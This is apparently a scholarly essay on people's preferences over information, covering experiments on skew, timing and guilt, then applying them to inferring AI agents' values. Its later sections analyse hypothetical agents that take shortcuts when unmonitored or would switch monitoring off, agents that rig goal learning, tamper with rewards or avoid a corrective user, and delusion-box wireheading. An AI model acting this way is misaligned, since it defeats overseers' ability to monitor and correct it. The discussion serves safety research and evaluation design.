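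Such a person's choices show that her feelings about certainty differ between winning and losing, but not which belief feels better. Her choices would be the same if we added z to her utility, making it rise all the way from z = 0 to z = 1, or subtracted z, making it fall all the way. Masatlioglu and colleagues interpret the behaviour in terms of preserving hope, which goes beyond this evidence. Everyone presumably wanted the $10, but that does not show that they wanted to spend half an hour believing they had won it.

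### Which theories fit

The taste for positive skew is a problem for theories in which people care about changes in their beliefs. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory of gains and losses, with two possible prizes, the pleasure of good news is proportional to the rise in the chance of winning, and the pain of bad news is proportional to the fall. The average rise and the average fall are both 0.125 for the strong positively skewed source and for its mirror image, and the later news under the cup balances in the same way, so the theory predicts indifference. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove this for all mirror-image pairs at even odds, both for this theory and for Ely, Frankel and Kamenica's theory of suspense and surprise. In the second experiment, however, fewer than 5% of subjects said they were indifferent.

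Duraj and He studied a version of this theory in which feelings grow less than proportionally with the size of the rise or fall. It does worse on this pair, because it favors the negatively skewed source, while most subjects chose the positively skewed one. Suppose again that a rise of x is worth √x and an equal fall is worth −2√x. Adding the feelings when the ball appears to those when the cup comes off gives −0.81 for the positively skewed source and −0.17 for the negatively skewed one. The negatively skewed source has the higher total however heavily losses weigh, because it tends to break good news into pieces and deliver bad news all at once.

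Kreps and Porteus's theory fits the majority, who preferred both early information and positive skew, if utility over interim beliefs is convex and becomes more convex as winning becomes more likely. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that the parameter values economists usually estimate from financial data satisfy this condition. The theory fits the minority who refused full information only if utility is concave for bad news and convex for good news, as the cubic function above roughly is. The results are also consistent with a theory by Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, in which people give extra weight to the best and worst beliefs they hold along the way. This theory can produce a preference for positive skew even if utility is otherwise linear in belief.

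### Changing the prior

Eliaz and Spiegler's impossibility results concern how one person ranks sources at different priors, so these experiments at even odds cannot test them. The online appendix to *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* reports a third experiment, in which the prior chance of winning was 10% in some sessions and 90% in others. It had 232 subjects, at Michigan and the University of Massachusetts.

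| Choice | Share at a 10% prior | Share at a 90% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Full information over none | 63% (of 35) | 89% (of 38) |
| Positive over negative skew, first pair | 65% (of 40) | 89% (of 36) |
| Positive over negative skew, second pair | 69% (of 42) | 85% (of 41) |

Since the experimenters assigned the prior by session, the first row suggests that about a quarter of people would accept full information when confident of winning but refuse it when expecting to lose. This resembles Eliaz and Spiegler's patient. But a utility over beliefs can explain any pattern of accepting and refusing full information, and the cubic function above produces this one. Earlier studies disagree about the effect of the prior. According to the appendix, two from the 1990s found that people wanted early information more when their chance of winning was higher, while several others, including one by Falk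 and Zimmermann, found mixed effects or none.

A decisive test would need the kind of partial source described earlier. Someone who refuses full information when her chance of winning is 10% would choose again when it is 90%, this time between full information and a source that reports "bad" to every loser and to one winner in 81. That source would leave her either with a 10% chance of having won or certain that she has. If she strictly preferred full information, no u(z) would be consistent with both choices. The experiments at Michigan and Massachusetts offered no such source, and no subject faced both priors.

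Masatlioglu and colleagues report that in an experiment by Gul and co-authors (2022), the average subject with a one-third chance of winning preferred a negatively skewed source to full information, while most subjects with a two-thirds chance preferred full information to a negatively skewed source. These choices would conflict with a fixed u(z) if, for instance, bad news from both skewed sources were conclusive and good news from both led to the same belief. But the skewed source changed along with the prior, so the reversal may come from the change in source.

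The premiums from the first experiment may be hard to explain with a fixed u(z). On average, subjects valued the strong positively skewed source 16.6 cents more than full information. The two sources differ only in that the skewed one leaves a subject with a belief of 1/3 three-quarters of the time, whereas full information would then resolve the remaining uncertainty. Under a fixed u(z), the average subject would therefore need to be paid about 22 cents to accept full information at a belief of 1/3. Yet subjects on average would give up about 9 cents to get full information at a prior of 10%, and 7.6 cents at even odds. A continuous u(z) could fit this pattern, but it would have a strange shape. A simpler explanation is that a belief of 1/3 feels different to someone who has just had disappointing news than to someone who held it from the start. This is only a suggestion, since the averages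 come from different people in small groups, and the list of payments stopped at 50 cents.

### The timing of information and how experimenters describe it

In *Attention and Dread*, Falk and Zimmermann (2024) used a deliberately simple design and found that most people also want to learn everything early. But later information became more attractive when subjects could keep their minds off an unpleasant event. A utility that depends only on beliefs cannot explain this effect, because being able to think about something else doesn't change the probabilities. The effect fits Golman and Loewenstein's theory, in which attention magnifies the feelings attached to a belief.

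People's preferences also depend on how the choice is described. Nielsen (2020), in *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, offered some subjects compound lotteries, in which chance determines the prize in stages. Other subjects chose between information sources that reveal a prize already determined. Subjects preferred to resolve uncertainty later with compound lotteries and sooner with information sources, and in both cases they were willing to pay to do so. According to Masatlioglu and colleagues, Nielsen also found that subjects preferred positive skew in information sources but not in compound lotteries.

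Kreps and Porteus's approach treats an outcome that has not yet been determined the same way as one that has been determined but is still unknown. If people treat them differently, an observer cannot estimate u(z) from choices between compound lotteries and then use it to predict choices between medical tests. This difference may also partly explain the dispute about what people want to know.

*The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* (2024) reports a similar discrepancy. Most subjects resolved uncertainty about the size of a payment gradually but uncertainty about a probability all at once, for losses as well as gains. Theories such as Kreps and Porteus's do not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. The paper proposes that people care about the process of taking in information, which it calls "process utility". An observer who ignored this could mistake a dislike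 of working through several small reports for a dislike of the beliefs they produce.

In 2010, Eliaz and Schotter studied whether people want information before a decision in which one option is clearly best, though still risky. The information could not improve the choice, but it could make people more confident in it. Golman and colleagues, in the work on attention discussed below, cite this experiment as evidence that people will pay for useless information. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that the uncertainty ended without delay, which left no time for hope or anxiety. They also note that interest in early information was much weaker once the decision had been made.

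Eliaz and Schotter's subjects seemed to prefer negative skew, but Masatlioglu and colleagues give a reason to discount this. Eliaz and Schotter used three-stage lotteries, and for a risk-averse person the negatively skewed option also resolved more of the uncertainty early. This makes a taste for negative skew hard to separate from a taste for early resolution. If people pay for confidence, their preference should depend on whether they still have a choice to make, even an easy one. A utility over final beliefs alone would not predict this.

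### Medical tests and intelligence tests

A ticket worth $10 may not arouse the feelings that keep people away from doctors. Field studies involve higher stakes but have weaker controls. In the study by Lerman and co-authors (1998) that Eliaz and Spiegler cite, 46% declined their genetic test results, so their aversion must have outweighed any practical benefit they saw in knowing. But their refusal does not show how they would have ranked other tests.

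Economists including Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) and Ganguly and Tasoff (2017) have since documented that some people avoid medical information. In Oster and her co-authors' model, people can hold optimistic beliefs until they take the test. On this account, people who refuse the test are protecting a belief that a Bayesian would not hold, so Eliaz and Spiegler's results do not apply to them.

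Masatlioglu and colleagues also studied skew by surveying 626 adults aged 40 or over about genetic tests for Alzheimer's disease. Between 5% and 10% of people carry a variant of one gene that lowers the risk, and 10% to 15% carry a variant of the same gene that raises it. Respondents said whether they would take a test for the protective variant, a test for the risky variant, or a test that identified both of their copies of the gene. The test for the protective variant is positively skewed, because it can bring strong good news but only weak bad news.

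Among respondents, 28% refused the full test, 29% refused the test for the risky variant, and 24% refused the test for the protective variant. The difference between the risky and protective tests came almost entirely from people who refused the full test. Of these, 19% would take the protective test and only 4% would take the risky one. On average, they wanted to be paid $29 to take the protective test, $37 to take the risky test, and $40 to take the full test. People who accepted the full test valued it most, at $26, and valued the risky test slightly more than the protective one.

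Compared with the second laboratory experiment, this is more direct evidence that some people who avoid full information will accept a positively skewed part of it. It is also less precise, because nobody took a test and the two partial tests differ in how much they reveal as well as in skew. Practical value would probably push choices the other way, since learning that one's risk is high should be more useful for planning than learning that it is low.

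Another study gave people real feedback on an intelligence test. Each of 600 online participants guessed their rank among 100 people, then ranked four options for what to learn about it. A person who guessed 40th could learn whether they had placed 30th or better, whether they had placed 50th or worse, both of these, or nothing. The first option is positively skewed and the second negatively skewed. Participants had a reason to answer truthfully because they were more likely to get an option the higher they ranked it.

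| Ranked first | People who preferred full feedback to none (493) | People who preferred none to full feedback (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Full feedback | 70.8% | 0% |
| Positively skewed | 20.9% | 24.3% |
| Negatively skewed | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| No feedback | 0% | 67.3% |

About two-thirds of each group ranked the positively skewed option above the negatively skewed one. Of the 107 avoiders, 31 preferred the positively skewed option to no feedback, so adding it to a choice between full feedback and none would lead them to learn something. But about 118 of the other 493 preferred it to full feedback, so they would switch to it and learn less. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore suggest that a doctor might offer a positively skewed test only to patients who have already refused the full one. A patient who foresaw this could refuse the full test to get the skewed one.

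### Attention and expected good news

Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, ran five online experiments in which 2,361 people could get information that had no practical use. In two experiments, the information was the answer to a riddle, which was neither good nor bad news. In the other three, it was how they had done on a test.

People wanted the answer more when the experimenters made the question seem more important and when it was fresh in their minds. Both results held for riddles and for test scores. A utility over beliefs can explain the effect of importance more easily, because the utility function u may be different for a question with more at stake. The effect of timing is harder to explain. If a delay changes neither what people believe about the answer nor how they value those beliefs, it should not change how much they want to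 know. A delay might change beliefs about a test score, if people forget how well they did, but this seems less likely to matter for a riddle they could not solve.

In the last experiment, people wanted their results more when they expected good news. Golman and colleagues present this as evidence against many earlier models. They say these models unrealistically predict that someone who avoids information when she expects bad news must also avoid it when she expects good news, a criticism they attribute to Eliaz and Spiegler.

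This reads too much into the criticism, which has that consequence only for agents whose utility over beliefs is concave. So if feelings about the test itself stayed the same, the experiment is evidence against concave utility, but not against u(z) in general. Evidence that attention matters even when beliefs stay the same is a better reason to prefer Golman and Loewenstein's theory.

### Guilt and convenient evidence

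Beliefs can also matter because they affect a person's conscience. Rimbaud and Soldà (2025), in *Avoiding the cost of your conscience*, identified people whose generosity depended on what they thought others expected, then observed which evidence these people sought. The researchers recruited 320 people online and paired them in a trust game. One player, the trustor, was offered a sure payment of either 15 or 75 cents, and could keep it or give it up so that the other player, the trustee, received 200 cents to divide between them. The trustee did not know which payment the trustor had been offered.

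A trustor who gives up 75 cents presumably expects more back than one who gives up 15. Of the 160 trustees, 98 reported believing this. The experimenters asked each trustee how much they would return in each case. Forty-three of the 98 returned more when the trustor had given up more, on average 88 cents rather than 53. Another 51 returned the same amount in both cases, and four returned less.

The trustees learned only then that they could look for evidence about the trustor's payment. If the payment was low, a silver envelope had a 50% chance of revealing this. In every other case it was empty. A gold envelope did the same for a high payment. Trustees could open one silver envelope, one gold envelope or one of each. If they learned nothing, the computer returned the average of the two amounts they had named.

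| Envelopes opened | Trustees who returned more for a high payment (43) | Trustees who returned the same in both cases (51) |
|---|---|---|
| Silver only | 60% | 18% |
| Gold only | 19% | 29% |
| One of each | 21% | 53% |

Most trustees whose returns depended on the trustor's expectations sought only the news that would let them return less. Rimbaud and Soldà infer that these trustees cared about their own beliefs about the trustor's expectations, not about the expectations themselves. A trustee who wanted to match the true expectations would have opened both colours, as 21% did.

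Bayesian updating complicates the interpretation because an empty silver envelope is evidence that the payment was high, raising the probability from 1/2 to 2/3. A trustee who returned the average amount, weighted by these probabilities, would then return about 76 cents. Her expected return would be 70.6 cents whichever envelopes she opened, because the updated probabilities average to the original ones (the martingale property). But the experiment's rule kept the return after an empty envelope at 70.6 cents, so opening only a silver envelope lowered the expected return to 66.3 cents.

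Rimbaud and Soldà imposed this rule to match a theory in which people treat all uncertain beliefs alike. The rule also made earnings depend on the choice of envelope. A trustee could have named generous amounts because that seemed right, and later picked the silver envelope to keep about four cents more. Rimbaud and Soldà found that people with more to gain from choosing silver did not choose it significantly more often, but with 43 trustees they could easily have missed such a tendency. A follow-up with another 320 people, which asked about the two returns on separate screens, produced results consistent with the first experiment.

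### Mistakes in choosing sources

All of these studies infer preferences from choices, so any systematic error in choosing could be mistaken for a preference. Masatlioglu and colleagues guarded against errors in updating by showing subjects the posteriors. They cite Ambuehl and Li (2018), who found that people who do not update by Bayes' rule make distorted choices of information when the information does affect a later decision. An experimenter who did not show the posteriors might mistake this distortion for a preference for some beliefs.

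Choices were noisy even when subjects could see the posteriors. In the second experiment, subjects answered two or three questions about positive and negative skew. For each pair of questions, between 65% and 76% of them preferred the same kind of skew both times. On each question, most subjects chose positive skew, so 57% to 65% would have given matching answers even if their two answers had been independent. That is a higher benchmark than the 50% from random choice that Masatlioglu and colleagues use. One answer did help to predict the other, so individuals seem to have had somewhat stable tastes, but a single choice is weaker evidence of a person's taste than the average is of the group's.

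When information is useful, an experimenter can calculate which source a subject should choose and check for mistakes. In *Eliciting Preferences and Private Information*, Xu (2020) offered subjects fourteen sets of tests. Within each set, tests that were more accurate in one state were less accurate in the other. Some tests could improve a later bet, and others, which Xu calls quacks, could not. Subjects often failed to distinguish the two kinds. Xu attributes this to failures of contingent reasoning, meaning that people do not work out in advance what they would believe and do after each possible report.

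The two advisers in the earlier example, where the agent acts only above a probability of 0.8, show how such an error could look like a preference. At even odds, the eager adviser and the reluctant adviser are each right 75% of the time, but only the reluctant one can change the decision. Someone who compared their accuracy would see no difference, and might choose the eager adviser because he is encouraging more often. An observer who assumed that she had reasoned correctly would conclude that she was willing to make a worse decision in order to hear encouragement.

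Rimbaud and Soldà list work by Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2021) on biased sources among studies in which people preferred positively skewed, confirmatory or less informative sources. An experiment could test how much of such a preference is due to error by offering people the same sources twice, once with only the sources' error rates and once with the resulting beliefs and best decisions worked out. People who had misjudged the sources should change their choice, while those who wanted the beliefs should keep it.

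## Inferring an AI system's values from the sources it consults

Software agents built on AI models also choose sources. Before it changes a company's database, such an agent may be able to search the documentation, read a sensor or ask an engineer, and it leaves a record of what it consulted. Suppose the record shows that it turned down a free report on whether its last change had caused a fault, and took a vaguer version instead. An observer might conclude that it would rather not know. That conclusion needs five premises:

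1. The system updates by Bayes' rule and expects to do so.
2. The observer knows its prior and every decision that the report could affect.
3. The sources cost the system the same.
4. The system compared the sources by their likely results and did not choose from a trained habit.
5. It strictly preferred a garbling to the original.

If the system also maximises expected utility and does not need to restrain its later choices, it must have preferences over its beliefs, and its utility over beliefs must be concave somewhere. The observation establishes only the fifth premise, so an observer has to establish the other four separately.

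### What happens when a premise fails

A system may decline a report because it expects to misread it and act badly as a result. It may also decline one because it plans badly. Suppose a machine is faulty exactly when two sensor readings differ, and each reading alone is as random as a coin toss. A system that looks only one step ahead will never take the first reading, because that reading alone gives no information about the fault. An observer who assumed perfect planning would infer that the fault did not matter to the system. *Inverse Active Sensing* (2020), which infers an agent's priorities from how it gathers information before a decision, therefore also considers agents that plan greedily or simply maximise information.

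The premise about the prior and the decision matters less when one source is a garbling of the other, because the garbling is never a better guide to the decision, whatever the prior. It matters a great deal for other choices. If an agent deletes a folder without checking for a backup, it may be nearly sure that a backup exists, or it may care little about losing the data. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes the general point that behaviour only partly identifies both an agent's model of the world and its reward. Even a garbling may be the better choice if someone reads the agent's logs, because the choice of source then has consequences beyond the information it provides. For example, a system that expects its overseers to reward caution has a reason to request reports it doesn't need.

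Sources seldom take equal time and effort either. A search uses computing time, while a question to an engineer interrupts a person and may take an hour. Suppose the engineer's answer is worth 0.30 to the system, less 0.15 for the engineer's time, while a search gives a garbled version worth 0.20, less 0.02 for the computing time. The system should search, since 0.18 is more than 0.15, but an observer who ignored these deductions would think it preferred the garbled answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) jointly estimates a Bayesian agent's utility and these deductions, which are known as information costs. Many combinations of the two fit the same choices, so the method returns a set of possible estimates for each.

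Trained habits are the most serious obstacle to inferring current systems' values from their sources. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) finds that agents picking products, hotels and papers favoured some websites even when another site's item met more of the user's requirements. It also finds that training which rewards better items can teach an agent to treat a site's name as a sign of quality. Agents could learn similar habits about search tools or human advisers. Such a habit guides choices, so it could be called a preference, but it is a preference for a name and gives no reason to expect the same choice when another source offers the same information. An observer can test for the habit by swapping the sources' names and leaving their reports unchanged.

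### Which questions matter to the system

Suppose all the premises hold, and an agent working on a company's software can find out whether a supervisor is monitoring the session. The agent assigns a 50% probability to being monitored. It can work carefully or take a shortcut, and the table gives invented payoffs for two such agents.

| Agent | Action | Monitored | Unmonitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Careful work | 1 | 1 |
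| A | Shortcut | −3 | 2 |
| B | Careful work | 6 | 1 |
| B | Shortcut | 2 | 2 |

Without information, both agents work carefully. If they could find out whether they were being monitored, both would take the shortcut when unmonitored, and the information is worth 0.5 to each. Both switch from the shortcut to careful work when the probability of monitoring reaches 0.2. They would rank all sources identically, because B's payoffs are the same as A's except that B gets 5 more in the monitored state, whichever action it takes. Yet A gets its highest payoff when it is unmonitored, while B gets its highest when it is monitored.

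The agents' willingness to pay for the answer shows that monitoring affects what they would do. This matters because an overseer presumably wants the agent to behave the same way whether or not it is monitored. The choice does not show which answer the agent would prefer to be true, or what it would do in each case. An agent that waited for approval when a supervisor was present, and otherwise carried on with permitted work, could have the same payoffs as B and would then choose the same sources. To learn what the agent does in each case, the overseer would have to look at its behavior after each answer. To distinguish A from B, the overseer could let them influence the state, for example by offering a switch that turns monitoring off, which A would use and B would not.

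### The same ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists face a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number, R(s, a, s′), to taking action a in state (situation) s and ending up in state s′. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions remain possible after an observer has seen unlimited data of a given kind.

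Behaviour never reveals a change to the reward function that Skalse and colleagues call redistribution, which raises the reward for some results of an action and lowers it for others so that the action's average reward stays the same. Potential shaping, known since the 1990s, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ can be almost any function of the situation and γ is the rate at which the agent discounts the future. These additions cancel over time, so the best actions stay the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent makes mistakes at random, and makes worse ones less often according to a standard formula, its behaviour determines the reward up to these two changes. The behaviour of an agent that makes no mistakes reveals less, since any reward function with the same best actions fits it.

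The term that Eliaz and Spiegler could not recover from choices of source is a redistribution in this sense, if we treat the agent's belief as its situation and its choice of source as its action. Suppose we add c·(z − p) to the reward for moving from prior p to posterior z. Since z averages to p under every source, the added term averages to zero and doesn't change which source the agent chooses.

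Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about a reward function is harmless if every candidate leads to the same result in the intended use, so an observer who only wants to predict which source a system will consult next can ignore c. The ambiguity can matter when conditions change. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, and the alternative pays 1.5 for certain. Rewards of 3 for X and 1 for Y average 2, as do rewards of 0 and 4, so an agent with either set of rewards would take the action. If X becomes 90% likely, the averages become 2.8 and 0.4, and only the first agent still takes it. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of the results differ between two environments, a redistribution of reward that leaves the averages in the first unchanged can give actions any average reward in the second. The proof requires that the reward depend on where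 an action leads, as a reward for arriving at a belief would.

They also show that combining two kinds of data narrows the possibilities further than using either alone, unless one already contains everything the other reveals. Most kinds of data they study have similar gaps within a single environment, so they suggest using several environments.

Later work has measured the ambiguity without removing it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate it, except perhaps in very narrow domains. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies Bayesian inference to the reward behind a language model's answers. It starts from a bell-shaped distribution over reward weights, centred on zero, and treats a wide final distribution as a sign that many reward functions still fit. This is a sensible precaution, but if no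 observation bears on some combination of weights, its estimate stays at zero, and an auditor could mistake this for evidence that the system is indifferent. *Learning from Failures* (2025) uses a model's failures as extra constraints and claims that they provably reduce the ambiguity. Such constraints can help only where rival reward functions predict different behaviour, so they cannot distinguish two functions that differ by c·z, which always predict the same choice of source.

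### Choosing whom to ask about a goal

All this relies on the average belief being the same under every source. It need not be the same if the agent is learning what its own goal should be. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function while already acting on it. A learning process, in their terms, gives the probability of each candidate reward function R after each complete history h of actions and observations. Let

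e(h) = Σ P(R | h) · R

be the average reward function after history h. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is riggable. With only two candidate goals, this means that the final probability of each goal must have the same average whatever the agent does. Bayes' rule guarantees this for beliefs about a fact, but a designer who writes a rule for learning goals has to make sure of it.

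Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to aim for. The child treats the answer as final. Success is worth 10 if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine, because banking is easier. What matters is what the parents would say:

| Parents' answers | Average probability of banking after asking the mother | After asking the father | Learning process |
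|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career with equal chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each gives either answer independently | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the last row, the child knows both answers beforehand and chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. A Bayesian who could predict her mother's answer would learn nothing from hearing it. The child's goal changes anyway, because the rule makes the answer define the goal. Asking the mother yields 10 and asking the father yields 1, so the child asks the mother. If asking her reduced the reward by 1 under either goal, the child would still ask her and get 9, although asking the father would be better under either goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process produces a guaranteed loss of this kind under some relabelling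 of its goals.

Here the choice of source does reveal which answer the agent finds more rewarding. The term that cancelled for Ann and Ben no longer cancels, because one parent moves the average to 1 and the other to 0.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if its probabilities could be beliefs about a goal that the world has already fixed. A child who learns which career to pursue by asking one parent meets this condition if the parents always agree, but not if they answer independently. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the goal. The average probability of each career is still the same whichever parent the child asks, so the martingale property holds, but it gives less protection than it seems to. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a chess program that will play white or black on the toss of a coin and should want its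 own side to win. Before the toss, the program can reverse the rule so that it will want the other side to win. Each side still has a 0.5 probability of being the one it wants to win, but the program reverses the rule because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

They also trained simple agents on a small grid, with money one step to the north, a stethoscope one step to the south, and the father nearer than the mother. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. An agent that had asked nobody gave each goal a probability of 0.5. For comparison, they trained a second type of agent that treated whatever goal the mother would name as correct, whether or not it asked her. The table scores both types against the goal the mother would name.

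| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Value by its own estimate | True value | Value for the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

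The agent whose parents both favour medicine has a convex utility over beliefs. If q is its probability that banking is the goal, the best it can expect, apart from the cost of walking, is the larger of 10q and 1 − q. The five-premise argument would wrongly attribute a concave utility to this agent because it appears to be avoiding bad news. It actually avoids both parents because asking either one would lower q from 0.5 to 0 for certain, which no report about a fact can do.

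Armstrong and colleagues propose defining an agent's goal by what people would have said if the agent had not interfered. In their example, an agent told to follow the goal that someone will write in an envelope in an hour could write that goal itself. The alternative is to tell it to follow the goal that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on. They concede that a process that lets people change the agent's goal while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

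In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse an agent that treats its goal as a fixed unknown fact and people's answers as evidence about it. They assume that the answers have no direct effect on the world or the reward, and carry no information about how the world works. Under these assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the answers is to make them more informative. It might press people too hard, but it would not choose a vaguer adviser over a clearer one, all else equal. If a system built on this plan chose the vaguer adviser, at least one of the designers' assumptions would be false.

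### Fake inputs and altered beliefs

Some agents can alter their own observations. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call any mechanism for this a delusion box. The agent sends the box a program, and the box applies it to each observation before the agent receives it. Their arguments are mostly informal and concern four idealised agents with unlimited computing power.

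A reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises a reward signal between 0 and 1, would program the box to show a constant reward of 1. It would do this at the latest when its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it could expect without the box. If r is 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds. An agent with a goal defined by its observations would use the box to fake the observations that count as success. An agent that wanted to predict its inputs correctly would use it to make them predictable. Only the fourth agent, which wanted to learn as much as possible about its environment, would avoid constant use of the box, because it could learn nothing about the world outside from a program it had written itself.

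The reinforcement-learning agent does not deceive itself. It can remember that the rewards are fake, unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine, and its beliefs about the outside world still average to its prior. The martingale property does not stop it from gaining by faking rewards, because it values an input whose average it can set wherever it likes. It can also leave its other observations untouched, so its choices among ordinary sensors might look normal. The prediction-seeking agent would prefer a constant report to an informative one, and an observer might mistake this preference for dread.

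Everitt and colleagues separate tampering with a reward function's inputs from tampering with the function itself. In one of their grid worlds, an agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects the function. An ordinary reinforcement learner changes the function to reward both and collects everything. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks. This agent, too, avoids a source, but it does so to protect its goal and is indifferent to what it would believe afterwards.

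To prevent tampering with inputs, Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. This deliberately gives the agent a utility over beliefs. A picture of a diamond taped to the camera earns no reward, because the agent knows it put the picture there. If the reward equals the agent's probability that a diamond is in the goal area, no choice of sensor can raise the reward on average, so the agent has to move the diamond there.

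The protection depends on the reward being linear in the belief. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent need be rewarded only when the task is clearly complete. Suppose that means a probability of at least 0.9, and that the agent currently puts the probability at 0.6. With a perfect sensor, it would receive an average reward of 0.6. A sensor that never missed a diamond, but reported one in a sixth of the cases where there was none, would move the agent's belief to 0.9 with probability two-thirds and to 0 otherwise. The agent would therefore do better with the worse sensor, averaging 0.67, as the prosecutor did better with a less revealing investigation.

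The proposal also requires that the agent not alter the model that forms its beliefs. Someone who could rewrite that model could raise the average belief without touching the diamond. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no reason to do this if it judges the future by its present model and ignores how later changes to the model would affect its actions. The reward function must also stay fixed and read the agent's beliefs correctly. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends the general approach. It accepts that the approach needs an accurate model of the environment, but argues that an agent without one would fail seriously in much simpler ways anyway.

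### A test of curvature over beliefs

An experimenter could try to make the five premises true. Suppose she draws one of a system's past answers at random from a batch of 20 without revealing which. The hidden fact is whether that answer was correct. If the system is told that 18 of the 20 were correct, its prior should be 0.9. The prior should be 0.5 for a batch with 10 correct answers and 0.1 for a batch with 2.

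The system chooses between a checker that is right 90% of the time and a copy of the checker's report that chance reverses in a quarter of cases. Both reports have the same length and arrive at the same time. The system then does a fixed, unrelated task, so that it holds its new belief for a while, and nothing it does can depend usefully on the report. These are the beliefs that each source can produce:

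| Prior | After the original report | After the garbled report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 or 0.50 | 0.95 or 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 or 0.10 | 0.70 or 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 or 0.01 | 0.21 or 0.05 |

In each row, a system with concave utility over beliefs would choose the garbling, and one with convex utility would choose the original. Varying the prior tests different parts of the utility curve. The experimenter could start many copies of the system from the same point, which she cannot do with people, and estimate the strength of the preference from how often the copies make each choice. Work on noisy behaviour by Skalse and colleagues shows that such estimates depend on knowing how the system makes mistakes.

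In some runs, experimenters could also ask the system for its probability before and after it sees the report, with no reward for accuracy. This checks whether its updated probabilities average to its prior. Other runs should omit the question, because a system trained to forecast well may seek information just to give a better answer.

The experiment needs two controls. The first replaces the system's past answers with coloured balls, a topic of no interest to it, to reveal any general habit of choosing accurate or short-sounding sources. The second lets the source's report affect a scored decision. If the system cannot pick the better source then, its choice when nothing depends on the report is weak evidence of its preferences.

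| Result | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No consistent preference at any prior | Utility roughly linear in belief, for this fact | Whether the system prefers one answer to the other |
| The original at every prior | Convex utility, or a habit of gathering information | Whether it values knowing or expects a use for the report |
| The garbling at every prior, but not for coloured balls | Concave utility over this fact | Which answer it would rather believe |
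| The original at some priors and the garbling at others | Utility that curves both ways, or depends on the prior | Which of these is true |
| Choices that change when the experimenter swaps names or positions | A trained habit | Any preference over beliefs |
| Stated beliefs that do not average to the prior | A failure of Bayesian updating, or inaccurate statements | How to interpret the choices of source |

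If the choices vary with the prior, the experimenter could use the earlier test to check whether any fixed u(z) explains them. That test combines a refusal of full information at one prior with a choice involving a partial source at another. Batches with 5 and 18 correct answers would give the priors of 0.25 and 0.9.

Stated beliefs could also provide some evidence of which belief a system prefers. Suppose the system starts with a 0.5 probability that it was right. The probability it states averages 0.6 after consulting one source and 0.5 after consulting another, and it knows this from earlier runs. If it chose the first source, then switched to the second when the experimenter swapped their effects, it would appear to prefer believing that it had been right. But it might only have learned that people reward confident answers, so the experimenter would need to repeat the choice in runs where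 the system never stated a belief.

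## Evidence on how language models update and choose information

A refusal of free information reveals the shape of a system's utility over beliefs only if the system updates by Bayes' rule, expects to do so, and chooses sources for the information they provide. Researchers have tested language models on some of these conditions, usually for other purposes. The models do best when they are given the probabilities, and much worse when they have to judge how strong the evidence is.

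### Tests of the martingale property

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, showed language models the results of 50 simulated flips of a possibly biased coin and had them generate more flips. The generated flips provide no new evidence about the coin, so a Bayesian's probability of heads should not change on average across many such continuations. Over 25 generated flips, most of the Llama 2, Mistral and GPT models tested stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Over 100 flips, more of the models drifted. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

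Falck and colleagues point out that small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each flip has a 22% chance of making at least one error in 25 flips and a 63% chance in 100.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measure that does not require knowing the right answers. GPT-4o read each step of a model's reasoning and rated the belief it expressed, b, between 0 and 1. Across many questions, they then fitted the line

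change in b = β₀ + β₁ · (b before the change) + error.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. A negative slope means that beliefs tend to return towards the middle.

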